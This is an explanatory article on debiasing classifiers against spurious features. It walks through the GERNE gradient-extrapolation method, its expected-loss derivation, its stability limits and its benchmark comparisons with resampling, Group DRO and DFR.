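# Debiasing classifiers without group labels by gradient extrapolation: the method, its assumptions and its failures

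## Spurious features, groups and worst-group accuracy

A classifier is a machine learning model that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns from labelled examples, but ordinary training does not require it to use the part of the input that a person would look at. If most training photographs of seabirds show the sea, a network can score well by recognising the sea, and will then misclassify a gull in a wood. The sea is a spurious feature here, and debiasing means reducing a classifier's reliance on such features.

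The problem also occurs outside bird photographs. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, cite chest X-ray classifiers that relied on physical traits of the scanner and failed to generalize to new hospitals, and hate-speech detectors that relied on dialect and raised a disproportionate number of false alarms. Fairly simple remedies exist if somebody has recorded which training examples carry the spurious feature, but usually nobody has. Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, proposed GERNE, a method for use with or without such records.

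### A classifier that looks only at the background

The standard test case is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set about 95% of the birds of each kind have the background one would expect. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, lists the counts:

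| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |

A classifier that ignores the bird and labels every image with a land background "landbird" and every image with a water background "waterbird" is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. Its 240 errors are all the landbirds on water and all the waterbirds on land, so its accuracy on both of those groups is zero.

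Real networks can come close to this. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training after one pass through the data, their network's average test accuracy was 93.8%, but its accuracy on the kind of image where it did worst was only 6.7%.

### Definitions

A core feature defines the class and stays predictive when the data change; the shape of the bird is one. A spurious feature, or spurious attribute, predicts the class in the training data but not in general. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put this more exactly. They treat an input as a combination of core features and attributes, and split the probability of a class $y$ given the input into three factors: one for the core features, one for how common the class is, and one for the attribute $a$,

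$$\frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})}.$$

This last ratio measures how much more often the attribute occurs in class $y$ than overall. With a spurious correlation, the ratio is well above 1 in the training data and equal to 1 in the test data. In the Waterbirds training set, 95.0% of landbirds and 5.0% of waterbirds appear on a land background, so a land background multiplies the odds of "landbird" by about 19. Sagawa and colleagues put half of each class on each background in the validation and test sets, so the background there carries no information about the bird's class.

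A group consists of all examples that share one class and one value of the spurious attribute. Waterbirds has two classes and two backgrounds, so it has four groups. The majority groups are landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, where the spurious feature agrees with the class. The minority groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, call the majority examples bias-aligned and the minority examples bias-conflicting. Since the class labels are already available, recording an example's spurious attribute is enough to determine its group.

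Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the model $f$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training examples, the loss $\ell$ being a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Sorting the sum by group shows where the trouble comes from:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$ and $L_g$ is the average loss within it. Landbirds on land make up 73% of this total weight and waterbirds on land 1.2%. A model that gives up on the waterbirds on land loses very little by ERM's measure.

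Average accuracy hides the failure for the same reason, so researchers report other scores. Worst-group accuracy is the test accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Group-balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of the accuracies on all groups (Yang and colleagues call it adjusted accuracy). The background-only classifier has a worst-group accuracy of 0% and a group-balanced accuracy of 50%, whereas random guessing would get about 50% on both.

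For a trained network, the scores are closer together but still differ a lot. In a single run of ERM, Kumar measured test accuracies of 99.7% for landbirds on land, 93.6% for waterbirds on water, 77.8% for landbirds on water and 57.3% for waterbirds on land. The worst-group accuracy is therefore 57.3%, and the group-balanced accuracy is 82.1%. Weighting the four figures by the training proportions gives 97.0%, while plain accuracy over the test images is 85.8%. Average accuracies from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers compute the average in the same way.

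### Training when group labels exist

Resampling changes which examples the model sees. One version draws each batch (the examples used in one training step) so that all groups are equally likely, which means repeatedly showing the same 56 waterbirds on land. Subsampling instead discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, leaving 4 × 56 = 224 images of Waterbirds. Repeating images balances the groups without adding variety. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of variety on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured digits. When half of each batch was bias-conflicting, but drawn from a pool in which only 1% of the examples were, accuracy on an unbiased test set was 67.2%. Accuracy rose to 78.0% when only 1% of each batch was bias-conflicting but the pool held about five times as many such images.

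Reweighting leaves the sampling unchanged and multiplies each example's loss by a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. A waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land, and the four groups carry equal total weight. On average, this gives the same objective as drawing the groups equally often. (Usage varies, and Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues use "reweighting" for a change in the sampling probabilities in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021).) In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan, Koh and Liang found that enlarging a model that already had enough parameters to fit every training example lowered its worst-group error under subsampling but raised it under reweighting. Once a model fits every training example, little loss remains for the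 weights to multiply.

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), the method of Sagawa and colleagues, drops the average altogether and minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weight of a group exponentially in that group's current loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the model on the weighted loss. The weights therefore follow difficulty, where reweighting follows size. Group DRO needs strong regularization, meaning constraints that stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly, because once every group's training loss is near zero the maximum is near zero too. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, ERM and Group DRO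 both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% under default settings. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, Group DRO reached 86.7% and ERM fell to 37.8%.

It is less clear how much Group DRO improves on simply balancing the groups. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for sampling the groups equally and 91.4% for Group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for every method and found 85.5% for ERM, 87.6% for equal sampling, 87.1% for Group DRO and 89.1% for subsampling, which used less than a twentieth of the images. The last three are within each other's error bars. The ERM figures differ by more than 20 points between the two papers, probably largely because of the wider search, so a method's gain over ERM depends heavily on how well ERM was tuned. Simple balancing is not always enough, however. On MultiNLI,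 where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, Group DRO beat equal sampling by about 8 points in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments and by 13 in those of Sagawa and colleagues.

### Three levels of group information

All of these methods require the group label of every training example. Yang and colleagues distinguish three situations, and most later papers use the same distinction.

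If both the training data and the validation data (examples held back from training to compare candidate models) have group labels, everything described so far applies directly.

Group labels may exist for the validation data only. One can then still measure worst-group accuracy on the validation set and use it for model selection, which means choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and when to stop training. Some methods also train on the labelled validation examples. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), for example, retrains the last layer of a network on them. Results on Waterbirds somewhat overstate how well methods work with only validation labels, because its validation set has balanced backgrounds within each class. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a random split of the available data would be as skewed as the training set.

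If there are no group labels anywhere, group-based methods can use only the class labels, and balancing the classes does not remove the spurious correlation. Balancing the 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds still leaves 95% of each class with the matching background, so the background-only classifier will still score 95%.

In the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, whose figures Asaad and colleagues reproduce, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 89.0% with group labels in both the training and validation sets, 78.5% with labels in the validation set only and 68.3% with none. Without group labels in the training set, Group DRO balances classes instead, so the ten-point difference between the last two figures comes from model selection. Idrissi and colleagues consider group labels most critical for model selection.

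### Why group labels are missing or coarse

Papers that work without group labels most often give cost as the reason. Someone has to go through the data a second time to record an attribute unrelated to the task, and CelebA has 162,770 training images.

A more basic difficulty is that annotators must know which attributes to record. Nobody labels X-ray images by scanner traits before suspecting that a classifier uses them, and Lee and colleagues note that finding the type of bias by hand is laborious. Some of the medical datasets in Yang and colleagues' benchmark also use the patient's race and gender as attributes, which a hospital may be unwilling to collect or release for privacy reasons.

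Even when group labels exist, they may be too coarse. CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, has annotations for mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. To train Group DRO, Idrissi and colleagues follow earlier practice and merge these into a single attribute that records whether a comment mentions any of the eight. By their count, 16.4% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest. Toxic comments about Muslims and toxic comments about men therefore belong to the same group, so high accuracy on one kind can hide low accuracy on the other.

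### The other datasets

The following datasets recur in the experiments on GERNE and competing methods. The figures for CelebA, CivilComments and MetaShift come from Yang and colleagues, and the others come from Lee and colleagues.

| Dataset | Classes | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Rare examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
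| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of an identity | 148,304 | 1,003 in the smallest group |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 2,276 | 196 in the smallest group |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Ten kinds of animal and vehicle | Ten image corruptions, such as frost or blur | About 45,000 | 228 to 2,242 in the minority |
| bFFHQ | Young or old face | Gender | 19,200 | 96 in the minority |
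| Colored MNIST, ten classes | Ten handwritten digits | Ten colours | 55,000 | 249 to 2,449 in the minority |

In Corrupted CIFAR-10 and the ten-class Colored MNIST, each class has its own corruption or colour, and the ranges in the last column cover versions with roughly 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% minority examples. Papers usually report accuracy on an unbiased test set for these two datasets. In bFFHQ, most of the women are young and most of the men are old, and papers usually report accuracy on the minority examples alone. CelebA's gender attribute is a binary judgement by an outside annotator. Bell and colleagues argue that nobody should use the dataset for benchmarking because it reinforces views of gender that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

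A second dataset is also called Colored MNIST. It has only two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, and two colours, with each class usually shown in its own colour. Bell and colleagues include a dataset of this kind in their comparison as CMNIST, an abbreviation others also use for the ten-class set, but accuracies on the two are not comparable.

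## How gradient extrapolation works when groups are known

Like resampling, reweighting and Group DRO, GERNE changes how much each group counts during training, but it does so less directly. At every training step it draws two batches, one with the dataset's group proportions and one with more even proportions, and computes a gradient from each. (A gradient lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to all the model's parameters, and subtracting a small multiple of it from the parameters lowers the loss.) It then updates the model with a third gradient, which lies on the line through the first two, beyond the more even one. Asaad and colleagues assume that the difference between the first two gradients gives a debiasing direction, meaning that going further along it makes the model rely less on the spurious feature.

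The basic form of the method needs the group label of every training example. A second form replaces these labels with pseudo-groups, which are guesses based on a biased model's confidence.

### One training step

Suppose there are $K$ classes and $A$ values of the spurious attribute. Let $\alpha_{ya}$ be the share of class $y$ that has attribute value $a$. In Waterbirds, $\alpha$ is 0.950 for landbirds on land and 0.050 for landbirds on water. For waterbirds, it is about 0.95 on water and 0.05 on land.

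The biased batch contains equally many examples of each class, and attribute $a$ makes up a share $\alpha_{ya}$ of class $y$. Drawing at random within each class produces these shares on average, so this batch requires no group labels. The less biased batch also has equal classes, but here the share of attribute $a$ is

$$\alpha_{ya} + c\left(\frac{1}{A} - \alpha_{ya}\right).$$

The bias-reduction factor $c$ is greater than 0 and at most 1. At $c = 1$, every attribute value is equally common within each class of the less biased batch. On Waterbirds with $c = 0.5$, the minority share in that batch is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.275, so about 27 or 28 of every 100 landbirds have a water background, compared with about 5 in the biased batch.

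Let $g_b$ and $g_{lb}$ be the gradients of the average loss on the biased and less biased batches, both computed at the current parameters $\theta$. GERNE combines them into

$$g_{ext} = g_{lb} + \beta\,(g_{lb} - g_b)$$

and updates the model by $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g_{ext}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The extrapolation factor $\beta$ sets how far the step goes past the less biased gradient. The next step starts with two fresh batches. A later application to images of tumour tissue, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images* (2025), uses the same update.

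Collecting terms gives $g_{ext} = (1+\beta)\,g_{lb} - \beta\, g_b$, so images in the less biased batch have a weight of $1+\beta$ and images in the biased batch have a weight of $-\beta$. If $\beta$ is positive, the second term pushes the model towards misclassifying the images in the biased batch, most of which are majority images. The larger push towards classifying the less biased batch correctly more than offsets this on average, but not necessarily in every case.

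### What the update minimizes on average

Write $L_{ya}$ for the model's average loss on the group with class $y$ and attribute $a$. If a batch has equal classes and attribute $a$ makes up a share $p(a \mid y)$ of class $y$, its expected loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{y,a} p(a \mid y)\, L_{ya}.$$

This formula is linear in the shares. In the combined loss $L_{lb} + \beta(L_{lb} - L_b)$, each group's loss therefore has the coefficient

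$$p_{ext}(a \mid y) = \underbrace{\alpha_{ya} + c\left(\tfrac{1}{A} - \alpha_{ya}\right)}_{\text{less biased batch}} + \beta\, \underbrace{c\left(\tfrac{1}{A} - \alpha_{ya}\right)}_{\text{difference}} = \alpha_{ya} + c(\beta+1)\left(\tfrac{1}{A} - \alpha_{ya}\right),$$

divided by $K$. Within each class the coefficients sum to one, because the shares $\alpha_{ya}$ do and the deviations $1/A - \alpha_{ya}$ cancel. As long as none of them is negative, they are ordinary proportions, and one could draw a single batch with exactly that composition. Differentiation is linear as well, so the same relation holds for the gradients. In expectation, GERNE's update is the one that ordinary training would make on a dataset with the shares $p_{ext}$.

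The result is easier to picture with $g_{rs}$, the gradient on a fully group-balanced batch. Since the less biased batch lies a fraction $c$ of the way from the biased batch to the balanced one, on average

$$g_{ext} = g_b + c(\beta+1)\,(g_{rs} - g_b).$$

The average update thus depends on $c$ and $\beta$ only through the product $c(\beta+1)$. The settings $c = 1, \beta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.5, \beta = 2$ both give a product of 1.5, so they correspond to the same loss, but they differ in how noisy the individual steps are.

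One small exception is that the equivalence is only approximate for networks with batch normalization, which most image networks use. The derivation assumes that each example's loss is independent of the rest of its batch, but batch normalization rescales a layer's outputs using statistics of the current batch.

### Class-balanced ERM, resampling and beyond

At $\beta = -1$ the product is zero and only the biased gradient remains, so the method is ERM with balanced classes. On Waterbirds this differs a little from plain ERM, because class balancing raises the weight of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 2.5% of the total.

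Whenever $c(\beta+1) = 1$, every group has the same expected weight, as in resampling. The simplest such setting is $c = 1, \beta = 0$, which uses the balanced batch alone. Another is $c = 0.5, \beta = 1$, which reaches the same average by extrapolating beyond a half-balanced batch.

Values above 1 give the minority groups more weight than the majority group. The table shows the majority group's weight within its class for $c = 0.5$, on Waterbirds and on the ten-class Colored MNIST with about 0.5% minority examples.

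| $\beta$ | $c(\beta+1)$ | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 72.5% | 54.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 45.5% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 27.5% | −34.8% |

Asaad and colleagues argue that this over-weighting should improve worst-group accuracy, because models tend to do worse on groups they rarely see. Raising $\beta$ beyond $1/c - 1$, where the groups are in balance, gives the most weight to the group that is scarcest within its class. The argument holds only if that group also has the highest error. In Waterbirds, landbirds on water are very slightly scarcer within their class than waterbirds on land (5.00% against 5.03%), but waterbirds on land had the lower accuracy in Kumar's ERM run, by about 20 points. GERNE gives these two groups practically the same weight whatever the value of $\beta$. Group DRO can give more weight to the harder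 one because its weights follow the current losses.

### How large β can be

As $\beta$ grows, the weight of every over-represented group falls, and at some point it reaches zero. Setting $p_{ext} = 0$ and solving for $\beta$ gives $\alpha / \big(c(\alpha - 1/A)\big) - 1$. This expression is smallest for the largest $\alpha$, so the most dominant group in the dataset determines the limit:

$$\beta_{\max} = \frac{\alpha_{\max}}{c\,(\alpha_{\max} - 1/A)} - 1.$$

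The minority groups need no separate limit. The weights within a class sum to one, so no weight can exceed one while the others are non-negative. Asaad and colleagues set the lower limit at −1, where GERNE is already class-balanced ERM.

For Colored MNIST with ten colours, $\alpha_{\max} = 0.995$ and $c = 0.5$, the limit on $\beta$ is 0.995 / (0.5 × 0.895) − 1 = 1.22. For Waterbirds, with two backgrounds, $\alpha_{\max} = 0.950$ and the same $c$, it is 0.950 / (0.5 × 0.450) − 1 = 3.22. A smaller $c$ permits a larger $\beta$, but the largest permitted product $c(\beta+1)$ stays at 1.11 for Colored MNIST and 2.11 for Waterbirds. Lowering $c$ therefore makes $\beta$ easier to tune without widening the choice of mixtures.

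Past the limit, the dominant group has a negative weight, so increasing the loss on that group lowers the total. In Colored MNIST at $\beta = 2$, digits in their usual colour would have a weight of about $-1/3$, and the model would raise its loss on them while lowering it on the rare colours. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class, so it has no upper bound. A model that can tell the groups apart by colour can therefore increase the majority's loss indefinitely, and the objective has no minimum.

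### Runs with four values of β

Asaad and colleagues trained a small network on this version of Colored MNIST with $c = 0.5$ and $\beta$ set to −1, 0, 1 and 1.2, running each setting three times. At −1, the network was accurate on the majority but did poorly on the minority and the unbiased test set. Accuracy on the minority validation examples and on the test set improved at 0 and again at 1. Training became more erratic at 1.2 and diverged once $\beta$ passed 1.22, as the formula predicts.

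The trouble at 1.2 is understandable even though no group has a negative weight there. The majority's average weight of 1% is the difference between two terms of about 120% each, 2.2 × 54.8% from the less biased batch and 1.2 × 99.5% from the biased one. If the majority images in one batch happen to be slightly harder than those in the other, the majority's net contribution to the gradient can have the wrong sign and be many times too large.

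The networks trained at $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ both classified nearly all minority training examples correctly. The one at $\beta = 0$ did better on the majority training examples, but the one at $\beta = 1$ generalized better. Asaad and colleagues infer that training should point in a debiased direction from early on, especially if the minority is small enough to memorize. This is plausible, but with $c = 0.5$ the run at $\beta = 1$ is exactly the balanced mixture, so the comparison shows that full balance generalized better than half balance. Only the run at $\beta = 1.2$ went beyond balance, and that run was unstable.

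### Tuned GERNE against its own resampling setting

Asaad and colleagues say that GERNE outperforms resampling. They reason that a balanced batch still contains many majority examples, from which a network learns the easy spurious feature first. Extrapolation is supposed to counteract this.

The cleanest test uses their own code to compare resampling, run as GERNE with $c = 1, \beta = 0$, with the tuned method. Scores are group-balanced accuracy for the first two datasets and minority accuracy for bFFHQ, with standard deviations over three runs.

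| Dataset and minority share | Resampling | Tuned GERNE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% | 77.68 ± 0.89 | 77.79 ± 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Colored MNIST, 1% | 84.36 ± 0.21 | 84.47 ± 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Colored MNIST, 2% | 88.15 ± 0.11 | 88.30 ± 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Colored MNIST, 5% | 91.98 ± 0.08 | 92.16 ± 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 45.10 ± 0.60 | 45.34 ± 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | 50.08 ± 0.42 | 50.84 ± 0.17 | 0.76 |
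| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 2% | 54.85 ± 0.30 | 55.51 ± 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% | 62.16 ± 0.05 | 62.40 ± 0.27 | 0.24 |
| bFFHQ, 0.5% | 72.13 ± 0.90 | 85.20 ± 0.86 | 13.07 |

On Colored MNIST, the gains at the three lowest minority shares are about equal to or smaller than the variation between runs. Two of the Corrupted CIFAR-10 gains, at 1% and 2%, are clearly larger than that variation, though below one point. The fact that all nine gains are positive means little, because GERNE's search includes the resampling setting, and the best of many settings will usually score at least slightly higher than that one.

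GERNE also beat Group DRO on these two datasets, by 5 to 16 points, but nearly all of that gain comes from balancing. With 1% minority examples in Colored MNIST, Group DRO reached 68.78%, resampling 84.36% and GERNE 84.47%.

The gain on bFFHQ is much larger. In an earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, Asaad and colleagues reported 69.80% for resampling and 77.10% for GERNE, and even that gain of 7.3 points is far too large to be due to chance. The published gain is nearly twice as large, and most of the change is in the tuned GERNE figure, so the size of the gain evidently depends a good deal on the set-up.

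### Gains from over-weighting the minority

GERNE's expected loss is a reweighted loss. Leaving aside the batch normalization effect, GERNE can therefore outperform resampling only if the best product $c(\beta+1)$ differs from 1 or the noisier gradient helps.

The first explanation fits the pattern in the table well. In Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, each class has ten groups, so each group has 10% of the class's weight at balance. Even if the majority's weight fell to zero, the nine minority groups would rise to only 11.1% each, which leaves hardly any room for over-weighting. In bFFHQ, each class has two groups, so the minority's weight can rise from 50% to nearly 100%.

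The bFFHQ score also leaves out any accuracy lost on other groups through over-weighting. It covers only the old women and young men, so a useless classifier that calls every woman old and every man young would score 100%. GERNE's network is surely nothing like that, but some of the 13 points may have been gained by misclassifying more young women and old men, whose accuracy the paper does not report.

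Whether it is a good idea to go past balance has been studied outside GERNE, with mixed answers. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analysed what happens when one retrains only the last layer of a network on imbalanced classes. They modelled each class as a Gaussian cloud and looked for the minority weight that minimizes the error of the worse-off class. With class shares $\pi_+$ (minority) and $\pi_-$, and a ratio $\delta$ of features to retraining examples, the best weight relative to the majority is

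$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}.$$

The first term is the usual balancing weight. The second is positive whenever the classes are unequal and the data finite. With a 20% minority and one feature for every five examples, the balancing weight is 4 and the formula gives 7. If $\delta$ exceeds $2\pi_+$, no weight can bring the minority's error down to the majority's. In experiments on CelebA, with straight hair (21% of images) as the minority class, the larger weight gave a much lower worst-class error when only 20 images were available for retraining. With 1,000 images, the two weights are nearly equal. These results concern classes and a linear last layer, whereas GERNE reweights groups and trains the whole network, but bFFHQ also combines few minority examples with many parameters.

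Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, come to the opposite conclusion. They argue that balancing weights are often too high already. A model that leans heavily on a few minority examples depends on the accidents of those examples, and this extra variance can outweigh the reduction in bias. For a linear regression with two groups that differ only in their average outcome, they derive the weight share of one group that minimizes the expected test loss:

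$$p^* = \frac{p_{te} + \eta\, p_{tr}}{1 + \eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\sigma^2 (d+1)}{n\,(a_1 - a_0)^2\, p_{tr}(1-p_{tr})}.$$

Here $p_{tr}$ and $p_{te}$ are the group's shares in the training and test data, $d$ is the number of features, $n$ the number of examples, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $a_1 - a_0$ the difference between the groups. (This $\eta$ is not the learning rate.) For a minority of 5% in training and 50% in testing, with 1,000 examples, 49 features, and $\sigma^2$ and $a_1 - a_0$ both equal to 1, $\eta$ is 1.05 and the best share is 27%. In GERNE's terms, with two attribute values and a balanced test set, the formula gives $c(\beta+1) = 1/(1+\eta)$, which is always below 1.

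The two analyses minimize different quantities. Stromberg and colleagues consider the worse-off class, while the formula of Holstege and colleagues concerns the average loss over the test population. This difference would explain why GERNE greatly improves a minority-only score but barely changes group-balanced accuracy. Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error...*, likewise find a trade-off in models with more parameters than examples, where weights that favour the minority improve its error and worsen the majority's. The difference is not a full explanation, though, because Holstege and colleagues found in their experiments on last-layer retraining that optimized weights generally improved worst-group accuracy as well. No value of $c(\beta+1)$ is right for every dataset, and one advantage of GERNE, shared by any reweighting method with an adjustable weight,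 is that its search range covers both sides of balance.

### Gains from gradient noise

Asaad and colleagues develop the other explanation in appendix B of their paper, where they compare GERNE with a simpler method called SW, for sampling and weighting. SW draws one batch with the same composition as GERNE's less biased batch and multiplies the majority and minority losses by weights that make its expected loss equal to GERNE's, so the two methods differ only in variance.

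Their argument assumes two classes of equal size, two attribute values and a minority so small that the biased batch contains practically none of it. The biased loss is then about equal to the majority loss $L_A$, and the less biased loss is $(1 - c/2)$ times $L_A$ plus $c/2$ times the minority loss. They also assume that good results require over-representing the minority early in training, so that the network fits the minority examples almost perfectly while it still makes errors on the majority. The minority's loss and its variance are then close to zero, and all remaining noise comes from the majority.

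Under these assumptions the variance of the SW loss is

$$\operatorname{Var}(L_{SW}) \approx \left(\frac{2 - c(1+\beta)}{2}\right)^2 \frac{2}{2-c}\,\operatorname{Var}(L_A),$$

and that of GERNE's loss is at least

$$\left((1+\beta)\sqrt{1 - c/2} - \beta\right)^2 \operatorname{Var}(L_A).$$

As $\beta$ approaches its upper limit, here $(2-c)/c$, the first expression vanishes but the second does not. Finally, Asaad and colleagues claim that the remaining noise helps the network escape from sharp minima, citing earlier work on random perturbations of the gradient. At a sharp minimum, the loss is low but rises steeply if the parameters change slightly. Many researchers believe that flatter minima generalize better.

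The variances do differ, and the difference can be much larger than their bound. That bound describes the case where the two batches share as many images as possible, which cancels most of the noise, but the published algorithm draws the batches separately. For $c = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, where the expected loss is the balanced one, the SW variance is $0.33\operatorname{Var}(L_A)$. GERNE's is at least $0.54\operatorname{Var}(L_A)$, and with independent batches it is $4\operatorname{Var}(L_A)$. Near the limit of $\beta = 3$ it would be about $21\operatorname{Var}(L_A)$, which fits the erratic training at high $\beta$.

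The premises are less secure. The assumption of a tiny minority suits bFFHQ but not CivilComments, and Colored MNIST has ten classes and ten colours rather than two of each. The near-perfect fit on the minority does agree with the runs at $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. But the derivation is about the variance of the loss, a single number, whereas noise in the gradient moves the parameters. The limit in which SW becomes noiseless is also a special case, because SW then ignores the majority and trains only on examples it has already fitted.

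There is no direct evidence that the noise improves accuracy. Asaad and colleagues call appendix B a "detailed ablation study", but it contains only the derivation and no training runs. They did not measure the sharpness of the minima that GERNE or resampling reached. They also did not compare accuracy at different values of $c$ with $c(\beta+1)$ held at 1, which would vary the noise without changing the expected loss. If noise does help, a smaller batch or a higher learning rate might provide it more easily.

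Other work treats variance as a drawback. A corollary in *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) shows that if resampling and reweighting give the examples the same importance, the gradient's variance is never higher under resampling. The usual argument for resampling over reweighting is that it is more stable in this way, and Asaad and colleagues themselves cite a paper on why resampling often does better. A moderate amount of noise may still be useful, but over-weighting explains the results without it. GERNE could also add extra noise on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, where there is little room for over-weighting, but its gains there stayed below one point.

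### Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments

On the three larger benchmarks, Asaad and colleagues compared GERNE with results from the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, using the same pretrained networks and data augmentation. They fixed $c$ at 0.5 for Waterbirds and CelebA and at 1 for CivilComments. The table gives worst-group test accuracies, and all the methods in it had group labels for both training and validation data. LISA, one of these methods, trains on blends of pairs of examples.

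| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.10 | 62.60 | 63.70 |
| Resampling | 77.70 | 87.40 | 73.30 |
| Reweighting | 86.90 | 89.70 | 65.30 |
| Group DRO | 78.60 | 89.00 | 70.60 |
| LISA | 88.70 | 86.50 | 73.70 |
| DFR | 91.00 | 90.40 | 69.60 |
| GERNE | 90.20 | 91.98 | 74.65 |

GERNE is 0.8 points behind DFR on Waterbirds, 1.6 ahead of it on CelebA and about 1 ahead of LISA on CivilComments. It is the only method in the table that ranks first or second on all three datasets. But the margins are small, and Asaad and colleagues chose GERNE's settings by worst-group accuracy on the test set, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

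The comparison with resampling is also less favourable to GERNE than it appears. Its 12.5-point lead on Waterbirds is over a resampling figure of 77.70%. Idrissi and colleagues got higher figures from equal sampling and subsampling, which reduce the lead to 2.6 and 1.1 points, though differences in set-up make this comparison approximate. Asaad and colleagues do not report results for GERNE's own resampling setting on these three datasets, so their results don't show how much extrapolation adds there. Balancing also introduces no new hyperparameters, a practical advantage that Idrissi and colleagues stress, while GERNE introduces two. An independent replication would help. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) includes GERNE among its baselines, but it takes baseline figures from the original papers wherever they are available, so it may not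 provide one.

In another experiment with known groups, Asaad and colleagues discarded CelebA's training set and trained GERNE only on the much smaller validation set. DFR, which trains a network on the full training set and uses the validation images only to retrain its last layer, reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.30%. GERNE reached 90.97% with settings chosen on the test set. When Asaad and colleagues instead trained GERNE on two-thirds of the validation set and used the remaining third to choose the settings, it reached 88.63%, still 2.3 points above DFR.

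## Replacing group labels with a biased model's confidence

Only the less biased of GERNE's two batches requires group labels. When these labels are missing, Asaad and colleagues first train a separate network and use its confidence to split each class into a likely majority and a likely minority. They then run the ordinary algorithm on these pseudo-groups.

### Sorting each class by confidence

The separate network, the biased model, has the same architecture as the final classifier. It also trains on class-balanced batches, but with twice the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and a tenth of the learning rate. Both changes make it harder for the network to memorize individual images, which should leave it more dependent on whatever simple feature fits most of them. Asaad and colleagues choose the biased model by its average accuracy over the classes, so this step needs no group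 labels either.

The biased model then gives every training image a probability of belonging to its true class. Within each class, the algorithm puts the fraction $t$ of images with the lowest probabilities in the pseudo-minority and the rest in the pseudo-majority. The pseudo-minority images are therefore the ones in each class with the highest cross-entropy loss under the biased model. On Waterbirds, $t = 0.05$ would select 184 landbirds and 55 waterbirds. The true minority groups have 184 and 56 images, so a perfect ranking would recover all but one of them.

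From here on, GERNE proceeds as it does with known groups. Each class always has two pseudo-groups, however many values the real attribute has, so the nine rare colours of each digit in Colored MNIST share one pseudo-minority. By the mixture formula for known groups, the pseudo-minority's weight within its class is

$$w = t + c(\beta+1)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - t\right),$$

and the pseudo-majority's is $1 - w$. The threshold $t$ is the same for every class and is a hyperparameter, like $c$ and $\beta$. When even the validation data have no group labels, Asaad and colleagues search only values of $t$ up to one half.

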